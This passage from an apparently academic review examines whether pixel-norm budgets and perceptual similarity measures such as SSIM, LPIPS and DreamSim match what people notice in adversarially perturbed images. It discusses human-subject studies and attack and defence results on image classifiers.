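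On the panda image, by contrast, participants noticed the fast-gradient perturbation at 4 levels, so the same budget allows perturbations of 4 to 8 levels that an attentive viewer can see. Sen and colleagues say that defending against these wastes the defender's resources, but that follows only if the defender aims to stop hidden changes. An image with a visible 8-level perturbation still shows a panda, so it remains a fair test image under Goodfellow's argument about copying labels.

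No single budget would remove both errors. A budget of 34 levels would cover every unnoticed version of the patch, but would allow fast-gradient perturbations at more than eight times the strength at which people noticed them on the panda. A budget of 3 would exclude the visible perturbations of the panda but widen the gap on the cat.

The threshold of 4 levels supports the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that their change of less than one level to a panda picture was imperceptible. But 4 levels is also the usual ImageNet budget, so a perturbation that uses the full budget can be at the limit of what a careful viewer can detect.

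### Limits of the experiment

Three photographs are enough to refute a claim about all photographs, but too few to show how large the mismatch usually is or whether L3 is the best norm in general. All three show a single animal in the middle of the frame, and two of the changes were designed for that layout.

Participants could also switch at any time between the original and the altered image, shown in the same place on the screen, which makes small differences much easier to spot. But each step was very small, and people can miss gradual changes. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

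Every participant saw the trials in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results for some changes more than others. The researchers did not control people's screens, except that nobody used a phone. These problems could have shifted the thresholds, but they are unlikely to explain the 25-level difference between the thresholds for the eyes and the scattered dots on the cat.

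### Ratings of attacked images

Most of the changes in that experiment were simple patterns that no attack would produce. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) used only real attacks. The researchers applied six attacks at five strengths each to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen people in a laboratory with controlled lighting saw each altered image to the right of its original and rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

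Fezza and colleagues then calculated how well 18 measures agreed with the average ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The rank correlation compares only the order of the images, and the linear correlation compares the values after fitting a curve. These are the results for the norms and three of the other measures:

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
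| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| Structural similarity | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Most apparent distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 |

L∞ was the worst of the 18 measures. Some of the attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, don't set a common limit on how much each pixel value can change, so a few large changes can produce a high L∞ in an image that looks almost untouched.

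Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable and that researchers should replace them with measures of image quality, but their own figures don't support this for L2. Only most apparent distortion, which models how people detect flaws in pictures, had a higher rank correlation than L2. Peak signal-to-noise ratio tied with L2 exactly because it is the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, so it must put images of the same size in the same order as L2. The two differ in linear correlation only because the fitted curve suited one scale better than the other.

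This differs from the poor result for L2 in the experiment by Sen and colleagues, probably because the perturbations were different. All six attacks follow a network's gradient, and most spread faint changes across the picture, so the perturbations differ mainly in strength. L2 measures strength well but fails when one change is a small patch and another covers the whole picture.

The wide range of distortion strengths also makes every measure look better. Some images were so distorted that viewers found them very annoying, while others looked untouched, and almost any measure can rank those correctly. A high correlation over that range doesn't show that a measure can identify the point at which a change first becomes visible, which an attacker with an L2 budget would need to know.

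Papers that introduce attacks sometimes include a smaller rating test. For *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), ten volunteers saw pairs of altered and original images for two seconds each and scored the altered one from 1 to 5. The test included 50 images per attack. Average scores like these can show that one attack's images look better than another's, but not how often people notice a change. A score of 4 also means slight distortion.

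### Without the original

People find it much harder to notice a perturbation when they have no original image for comparison. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, people judged single images. At a budget of 16 levels, they caught 42% of the altered images and correctly marked 98% of the clean ones. At a budget of 8, they caught 27.4% of the altered images and correctly marked 93.1% of the clean ones.

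Half of the images were clean, so participants classified about 70% of all images correctly at a budget of 16 levels and about 60% at 8, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection rates were low partly because participants called an image perturbed only when they were fairly sure. A reward for catching altered images would probably have led them to catch more, but also to raise more false alarms.

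Most people therefore missed L∞ changes four times as large as the 4-level change that participants noticed on the panda. The comparison is rough because the pictures and attacks were different, but having the original probably explains much of the gap. An L∞ budget meant to describe what an inspector would miss doesn't account for whether the inspector has something to compare the image with.

*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* considers people who perturb photographs of themselves so that software can't match their faces to their names. They presumably care how the pictures look because they want to look normal to their friends, not because an inspector will check them. Claims that such changes are imperceptible rest on norm bounds, and the paper notes that little research has examined how well these bounds match perception.

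### Visible changes that people read past

People may see a perturbation and ignore it. In the early study of handwritten digits, most online workers still read the altered digits correctly, so the researchers concluded that people could not perceive the perturbation. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) took 100 digits altered by the same attack and asked 200 people to guess which other digit the machine had classified each one as. The answers matched the machine's more often than chance would predict for 89% of participants and 73% of images.

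To do this, people must have seen the altered pixels and made something of them, so the change was not invisible.

From this and seven other experiments, Zhou and Firestone concluded more broadly that human intuition is a good guide to a network's mistakes. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this conclusion. Its analysis found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across participants and images. In new experiments that controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. Participants may have guessed from surface features such as colour. This is a serious objection to the claim that people and networks see alike, but a much weaker objection to the claim that people saw the altered pixels, since guessing from a feature requires seeing it.

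### Changes that influence people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations can fool people as well as networks. They built perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, with an added layer that blurred the image away from the centre of gaze, roughly as the eye does. They used an L∞ size of 32 levels, large enough for people to see but small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the right class.

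Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had to choose between two classes such as cat and dog. In one condition, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. Flipping does not change the perturbation's Lp norm for any p.

Participants made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. This was true of 22 of 35 people in the cat and dog trials, 16 of 24 in the spider and snake trials, and 23 of 32 in the broccoli and cabbage trials. Both perturbations were the same size, so the difference came from how the pattern lined up with the picture.

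In another condition, both answers offered were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed by 40 levels towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups of images, they chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

Elsayed and colleagues also reject defining adversarial examples as imperceptible. They argue that under that definition no adversarial example could fool a person, because a person who changes their answer has perceived something different.

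Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to sizes that attack papers normally use. Their first experiment appears to be the 2018 study, because the numbers of participants match, so it isn't independent support. When they repeated its cat and dog task without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the flipped controls. They acknowledge that a perturbation of 32 levels may have covered up important parts of some pictures.

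The next three experiments avoid that problem. About 390 people took part in each. They saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. The perturbations had L∞ sizes of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. In one experiment, the picture might be of an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat.

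*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants chose which of two versions of an image looked more like a cat, when neither looked anything like one. Participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary, but they picked the version perturbed toward "cat" more often than chance. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation and was still reliable at 2 pixel levels on the 0–255 scale.

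The effect was also very small. With perturbations of 2 levels, people's choices matched the attack on 52% of trials in this experiment, where chance is 50%. A neural network that the attack had not used made the matching choice 85.3% of the time. Detecting the difference from chance took hundreds of participants, and such a perturbation would have almost no effect on one person looking at one picture. Veerabadran and colleagues worry more about the effect on populations, since someone could apply such changes automatically to many images, but they did not test whether perturbations can alter judgements that matter, such as how trustworthy a politician looks.

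The effect nevertheless complicates the idea of an imperceptible change. On a 256 × 256 colour image, a change of 2 levels has an L2 norm of at most 3.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, well below the norm of about 9 at which the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues designed began to change the category people named. People shown the smaller change name the picture as before and may report no difference, but their forced choices between two versions show that the change has some effect on them. The threshold therefore depends on the question as well as the image, and experiments that rely on people reporting a difference will tend to find a higher one.

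Two perturbations with the same norm can differ in visibility. In one of the experiments, the second version of each picture had a mirror image of the first version's perturbation, so the two perturbations had the same norm for every p. In a separate check, people found the unmirrored versions more distorted. Veerabadran and colleagues report that this difference did not explain which version people chose.

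They also compared perturbations at 16 levels from a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. About 396 people saw one version of a picture from each network, both aimed at the same wrong class, and chose the self-attention version as looking more like that class roughly 61% of the time. The self-attention network's perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people seem to be sensitive to changes there.

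## Whether other image-similarity measures match people better

Pixel norms mispredict what people notice partly because they ignore where a change falls and what surrounds it. Computer-vision researchers have built several measures that take more of this into account. Structural similarity, earth mover's distance and network features all did worse than the L3 norm in Sen and colleagues' small experiment, but the experiment tested only one version of most of these measures. The measures correct different faults of pixel norms, and the evidence from human studies also differs between them.

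### Structural similarity

A norm gives a perturbation the same size whatever picture lies underneath. Structural similarity (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For a window x in one image and the matching window y in the other, it is

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

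Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is large when brightness rises and falls together in the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants (about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images) that keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

The formula gives different scores to changes with the same L2 norm. In these examples, the window has an average brightness of 100 levels and the typical change is 8 levels per pixel.

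| Window | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Textured (standard deviation 20) | Every pixel 8 levels brighter | 0.997 |
| Textured (standard deviation 20) | Random noise of 8 levels | 0.93 |
| Nearly flat (standard deviation 2) | Random noise of 8 levels | 0.51 |

The flat window correctly gets the lowest score, since noise is easiest to see on a plain background. Wang and colleagues checked SSIM against people's quality ratings of 344 photographs that they had compressed with JPEG or JPEG 2000. Those ratings are good evidence about compression, but an attacker can change an image in quite different ways.

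Sharif and colleagues give examples where SSIM disagrees with human judgment. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of them scored only 0.77 against a copy with random noise added. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face swapped in, but 0.87 against a noisy copy. The slightly rotated horse that a network classified as a truck scored 0.36 against the original. Any SSIM threshold low enough to accept the rotated horse would also accept the other animal and the swapped face.

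SSIM's low score for the noisy copies is defensible if SSIM is meant to measure visible damage, because people can see the noise, but its high score for a different animal is wrong under any meaning of similarity.

SSIM still carries information that L2 lacks. In the user study by Sharif and colleagues, people recognised far more of the CIFAR-10 images altered to keep SSIM high than of those altered to make it low, although both sets were at the same L2 distance from the originals.

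### Colour difference

Pixel norms also treat equal steps in red, green and blue as equally visible, which they are not. CIEDE2000, a formula that the International Commission on Illumination published in 2001, first converts each colour to lightness (L′), chroma (C′, how vivid it is) and hue (H′). Leaving out constants that equal 1 under standard viewing conditions, the difference between two colours is

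ΔE₀₀ = √[ (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC′/S_C) · (ΔH′/S_H) ]

The S terms shrink differences in regions of colour space where people are less sensitive, and R_T corrects a distortion among blues. For example, S_C = 1 + 0.045 C̄′, where C̄′ is the average chroma of the two colours. A chroma difference of 2 counts as about 2 near grey, where S_C is close to 1, but as only 0.43 between two vivid colours whose average chroma is 80. An attacker who uses the formula to measure changes can therefore hide larger ones in vivid areas.

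Colour scientists fitted the terms of the CIEDE2000 formula to several thousand judgements of pairs of colour samples. This is more direct evidence about eyesight than most of the alternatives have, but the viewers compared plain samples, not single pixels inside a photograph. The formula also compares one position at a time, so a slight rotation still produces large differences. It gives a separate number for every pixel, and researchers have to combine these into one. For their 2020 attacks based on CIEDE2000, Zhao, Liu and Larson took the L2 norm of the colour differences.

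### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance deals with small movements. It treats an image as piles of brightness on a grid and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into the other:

W(x, x′) = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its value in x, and the amounts arriving at it must add up to its value in x′.

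Suppose an image contains one white pixel on a black background. Moving the white pixel changes two values between 0 and 1, so L0 is 2, L2 is 1.41 and L∞ is 1 however far it moves. The Wasserstein distance is 1 if the pixel moves by one position and 20 if it moves by twenty. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter used a Wasserstein distance to limit attacks in 2019.

The measure is defined only for images with the same total brightness. If a researcher rescales two images to make their totals equal, the distance between a picture and a copy twice as bright is zero. Nobody fitted the formula to human judgements. Sen and colleagues tested an earth mover's distance, another name for the same idea, but their version ignored position, and accounting for position is what makes this measure attractive.

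### Distances learned from networks

SSIM, CIEDE2000 and the Wasserstein distance each repair one fault by hand. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead compares how a trained network responds to the two images. Early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and colours and later layers to textures and parts of objects, so a difference between responses can reflect a change of pattern and not only a change of pixel values. The distance is

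d(x, x′) = Σⱼ (1 / WⱼHⱼ) Σ ‖wⱼ ⊙ (aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(x′))‖₂²

The inner sum runs over all positions in layer j, which is Wⱼ wide and Hⱼ high. At each position, aⱼ is the list of the layer's responses, scaled to length 1. The weights wⱼ determine how much each kind of response counts (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry).

The LPIPS weights are learned from a dataset called BAPPS, in which people saw a reference patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the reference. A small extra network turns the two LPIPS distances into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the weights to match the predictions to people's choices (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023, *R-LPIPS*).

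LPIPS's reported score for agreement with people on this dataset, where guessing would score 50%, was 83.5% for distortions produced by neural networks and 74.6% for traditional ones such as noise and blur. It was only 65.5% for recoloured images and 60.9% for the output of deblurring software. People often disagree with each other on these comparisons, so even a perfect measure would score below 100%.

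People in these tests judge only which of two distorted patches is closer to the original, not when a change becomes visible, so the results can't be used to set a perturbation budget.

### Replacing the norm ball with an LPIPS ball

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi tested whether LPIPS could supply such a budget. Ideally, they would use the set of all altered images that fool the model and that people cannot tell from the original. Nobody can compute that set, so they replace it with all images within an LPIPS distance ε of the original, and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. Their version of LPIPS omits the learned weights and takes the square root of the sum.

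An LPIPS ball is harder to search than a norm ball. For a small step, the features move by about Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best step of LPIPS size η is

δ = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖(J⁺)ᵀg‖₂

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. This step favours changes that raise the loss while barely moving the features. If the features were simply the pixels, it would reduce to the ordinary L2 step. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it, because J is far too large to invert, and call the attack perceptual projected gradient descent. Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, maximises the loss minus a penalty for leaving the ball. Whenever it ends up outside, it restarts with a penalty ten times heavier, for at most five rounds, and then moves the result back inside if necessary.

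To measure how visible each attack was, the researchers showed online participants pairs of images, one natural and one altered. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and participants said whether the two were the same or different. Participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They also saw identical pairs and called 4.1% of them different, so figures near that level mean that hardly anyone noticed the alteration. The table gives the share of altered pairs that participants called different.

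| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (600, 1,200 and 2,400 levels) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG (changes to compressed data) | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial (pixels shift slightly) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual projected gradient descent (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

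The average LPIPS distance of each kind of attack, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with these percentages, the best result among the measures they compared. The others included L2, SSIM and LPIPS with other networks. Even LPIPS from an untrained network did better than L2.

The correlation is impressive, but it compares 21 averages, one for each attack at each budget, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change to a particular image. The attacks in the last two rows had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, yet people noticed one three times as often as the other. The stronger attack probably came closer to this limit, and it was better at finding visible changes that barely increase the LPIPS distance. Laidlaw and colleagues describe its images as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with people noticing the change in 27% of pairs when the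 false-alarm rate was 4.1%.

Their defence, perceptual adversarial training, trains a classifier on attacks within the LPIPS ball. They used the medium budgets to compare it with ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes. The figures are the percentages of images each model labelled correctly.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five attacks |
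|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| On L∞ attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| On L2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| On LPIPS attacks | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

The last model never saw any of the five attacks in training, yet it resisted all five on 32.5% of images, well over twice the next best figure. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by measuring the attacks. Equally visible attacks have similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 or L∞ distances, so an L2 or L∞ ball that covered them all would have to be huge. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the same method resisted all four unseen attacks on 27.8% of images, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on those four attacks.

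This is the best practical evidence that a perceptual measure can do something a norm can't. But the LPIPS model's accuracy on unaltered images was 16.5 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, and it was less robust to L∞ attacks than the model trained on them. Its accuracy fell to 2.4% under Laidlaw and colleagues' Lagrangian attack.

### Attacks on the measure itself

LPIPS is a neural network, so it has adversarial examples too. An attacker can make it assign a large distance to two images that look alike, or a small distance to two images that look different.

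Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.05, about 13 levels, to push the LPIPS distance between ImageNet-100 photographs and their altered copies above 0.5 for nearly every image, which they take to mean visibly different. They describe the perturbation as nearly imperceptible but ran no test with viewers, and the description is doubtful because Laidlaw's participants noticed 39% of L∞ changes at only 8 levels. Their second experiment is more convincing. Changing one of the two patches in a BAPPS trial by at most 8 levels cut LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0% on network-made distortions and from 74.6% to 64.2% on traditional ones.

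Their remedy, R-LPIPS, keeps the LPIPS formula but learns the weights on attacked images. Under the same attack, it matched people's judgments 75.2% and 66.3% of the time on those two kinds of distortion. On traditional distortions without an attack, it matched them 70.9% of the time, slightly less often than LPIPS.

Ghazanfari and colleagues then used R-LPIPS as the limit for new attacks on the CIFAR-10 models that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained. The better of the two models had kept 9.8% accuracy against the Lagrangian attack with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but kept only 0.2% with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the defence breaks easily. However, their own measurements show that R-LPIPS gives smaller distances than LPIPS for the same perturbation, so a limit of 0.5 may allow much larger changes. They say that the changes are invisible but, again, did not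 ask viewers. Without a human study to match the two scales, they cannot rule out that part of the drop in accuracy comes from allowing larger changes.

A different reply is to prove that the measure can't change much. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, first attacked DreamSim, a newer measure that combines the features of three large networks. Its distance is

d(x₁, x₂) = 1 − cos(f(x₁), f(x₂))

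where f(x) is the combined list of features and cos is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. Researchers had tuned DreamSim on a dataset called NIGHT, in which people also chose the closer of two variations of an image. It matched their choices 96.2% of the time. After an attack on the reference image with an L2 norm of 0.5, it matched 46.3%, and after an attack of 2.0 it matched 0.9%. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 norm of 0.5 is a typical change of a third of a level per value.

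LipSim uses a network that limits how far its features can move. For any perturbation δ, the features of x + δ are at most ‖δ‖₂ away from the features of x, and every feature list has length 1. It follows that

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| = |(f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁)) · f(x₂)| ≤ ‖f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

so the distance can never change by more than the L2 norm of the perturbation. LipSim matched people on 85.6% of the unattacked choices, more than ten points below DreamSim, but it still matched 72.2% after the attack of 2.0. Ghazanfari and colleagues also give certified scores, which no attack of the stated size can lower. A version that matched people on 82.9% of unattacked choices has a certified score of 66.4% for L2 changes of up to 36/255, and 23.5% for changes of up to 108/255.

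The guarantee is that a small L2 change produces a small perceptual distance, so it reintroduces the assumption about pixel norms that perceptual measures were supposed to replace. The assumption is harmless here because the changes are too small for anyone to see, but the proof doesn't help judge how large a visible change is.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports a robust measure that still agrees with people. It uses features from adversarially trained CLIP models. Without tuning on human judgements, it outperformed existing measures, and after tuning it matched the best of them while remaining robust. A filter for explicit images that used the measure stayed accurate under attacks that completely defeated filters using standard measures.

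Inflated distances matter in that application because a filter that searches for near-copies of known images fails if a tiny change makes a copy look unrelated. Underrating changes that people can see is a worse problem for setting a perturbation budget, and these robustness tests mostly don't measure it. An attack inside a perceptual ball searches for images that fool the classifier at a small measured distance, so it will exploit any visible change that the measure underrates.

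### People judge attacks without norm bounds

Attackers can also ignore pixel norms and recolour a wall or regenerate a whole image. Because these attacks have no pixel-norm limit, researchers have relied on automatic measures or small user studies to judge how the images look. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) designed a standard human test and applied it to six such attacks. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

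Each of 346 participants rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones, in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they understood the task. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the six attention checks.

An attack counts as imperceptible if the average rating of its images is within 0.2 points of the average rating of real ones:

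|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ 0.2

R is a person's rating and E is the average. Fazlija and colleagues chose 0.2 because, in simulations that drew smaller groups from their first three experiments, ratings of real photographs varied between groups by about that much.

Fazlija and colleagues also start by assuming that the gap between the two groups is larger than 0.2, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. Many other studies look for a significant difference and, if they find none, treat the groups as equal. With that approach, a small or careless study can make a perceptible attack look imperceptible.

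| Attack | Type | Altered images | Real images | Gap | Fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |

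None of the attacks came close to passing. The smallest gap, from the attack that fooled the classifier least often, was more than five times the tolerance. A seventh attack, which Fazlija and colleagues tested later, had a gap of about 1.0 and a success rate of under 4%. The classifier had been trained on L∞ attacks of 4/255, so the attacks had to make larger changes than they would against an ordinary network. These results therefore don't show how the attacks would look against a less robust classifier.

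Of the three meanings of "small", this test concerns whether images are unsuspicious, since participants did not see the original next to its altered copy. Because the definition uses average ratings, an attack can pass even if some of its images are obvious fakes. Suppose 19 of every 20 altered images earn the same ratings as real photographs, about 0.92, and everyone rates the twentieth −2. The average falls by only 0.15, and the attack passes.

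The ratings of real images also depend on the altered images shown with them. They dropped from about 0.9 or higher to 0.59 when the altered images came from AdvPP, whose images were relatively convincing, apparently because participants became suspicious of all the images. Fazlija and colleagues therefore advise against comparing attacks based on small differences in average ratings.

They then checked whether 15 automatic measures, including SSIM, LPIPS and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, could predict the average rating of each altered image. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a learned measure that uses an image's content to weight the regions where quality matters most. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. The best measure for Natural Color Fool was the peak signal-to-noise ratio,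 which ranks images exactly as L2 does, but its correlation was only 0.15.

These correlations are far below the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues report, but the two results are not directly comparable. Laidlaw's participants compared each altered image with its original, and the 0.94 is a correlation between averages over attacks of very different strength. Fazlija's participants judged single images, while all 15 measures compare an image with its original. A wall changed from cream to pale blue is far from the original on most measures but may look natural to someone who never saw the original.

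The correlations are also weak partly because some images had few ratings. Participants in the Natural Color Fool study gave about 3,050 ratings to 1,839 altered images, fewer than two per image, so the average for any one image is very noisy and no measure could have predicted it well. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation there was still only 0.10.

Measures that compare whole collections of images did worse. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic scores into one ranking, and Natural Color Fool, the attack that people found least convincing, ranked first. They also had GPT-4o, a model that takes images and text, rate the images. It rated 89% to 95% of the images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack negatively, but only 29% of those from AdvPP. A model like this may be useful for rejecting bad attacks early, but it would have passed most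 of the images from AdvPP, the attack where a human check mattered most.

### Reporting many measures at once

Because no single measure is reliable, some papers now report several. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nine, on the grounds that the measures can disagree about adversarial images and that attackers can optimise against any one of them. Six compare the altered image with its original, including LPIPS, TOPIQ and multi-scale SSIM. Two score the altered image alone, and one compares the whole set of altered images with the originals.

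One method adds a penalty to existing attacks so that fewer pixel values sit at the edge of the L∞ budget. With or without the penalty, an attack usually reaches the full budget of 16 levels, so the two versions are the same size in L∞, but they score differently on the similarity measures. Across seven attacks, the penalty reduced LPIPS by 17% on average, and it improved every measure for every attack with one exception.

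Dai and colleagues also compare attacks at equal success rates instead of equal budgets. Plain projected gradient descent looks clean at a budget of 16 levels, but it fools the tested models only 32% of the time. Stronger attacks reach that rate with a much smaller budget, at which they score better on the panel of measures. This seems fairer than comparing attacks at a fixed ε, and it would also be useful with any other measure of appearance, including human ratings.

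Reporting a panel of measures helps prevent researchers from choosing whichever one favors their attack. If an attack improves on nine measures, the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one. But when the measures disagree, the panel doesn't show which ones match human judgment. At 16 levels, for example, an attack called OPS has the best NIQE score of the seven original attacks but the worst TOPIQ and FID scores. NIQE measures how natural an image looks by itself, while FID compares whole sets of images.

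Agreement between the measures is not conclusive either, because several of them compare similar features and can share a mistake, as happened with the combined ranking in Fazlija's study. Dai and colleagues also chose the penalty strength for each attack to get the best scores on the same 1,000 images they report, so their improved scores come from tuning to the panel of measures.

Sharif and colleagues explain why adding measures may not help. Requiring an image to satisfy several limits excludes every similar image that any one of them wrongly excludes. If satisfying any one limit is enough, the combination admits every image that any of them wrongly admits. Requiring every limit can still reduce the number of wrongly admitted images, so this approach is useful for rejecting bad attacks, but it can't show the point at which a change becomes visible.

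Dai and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures coincides with human perception and call studies with participants the natural next step. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of such a study at about £215 for one attack and 50 participants.
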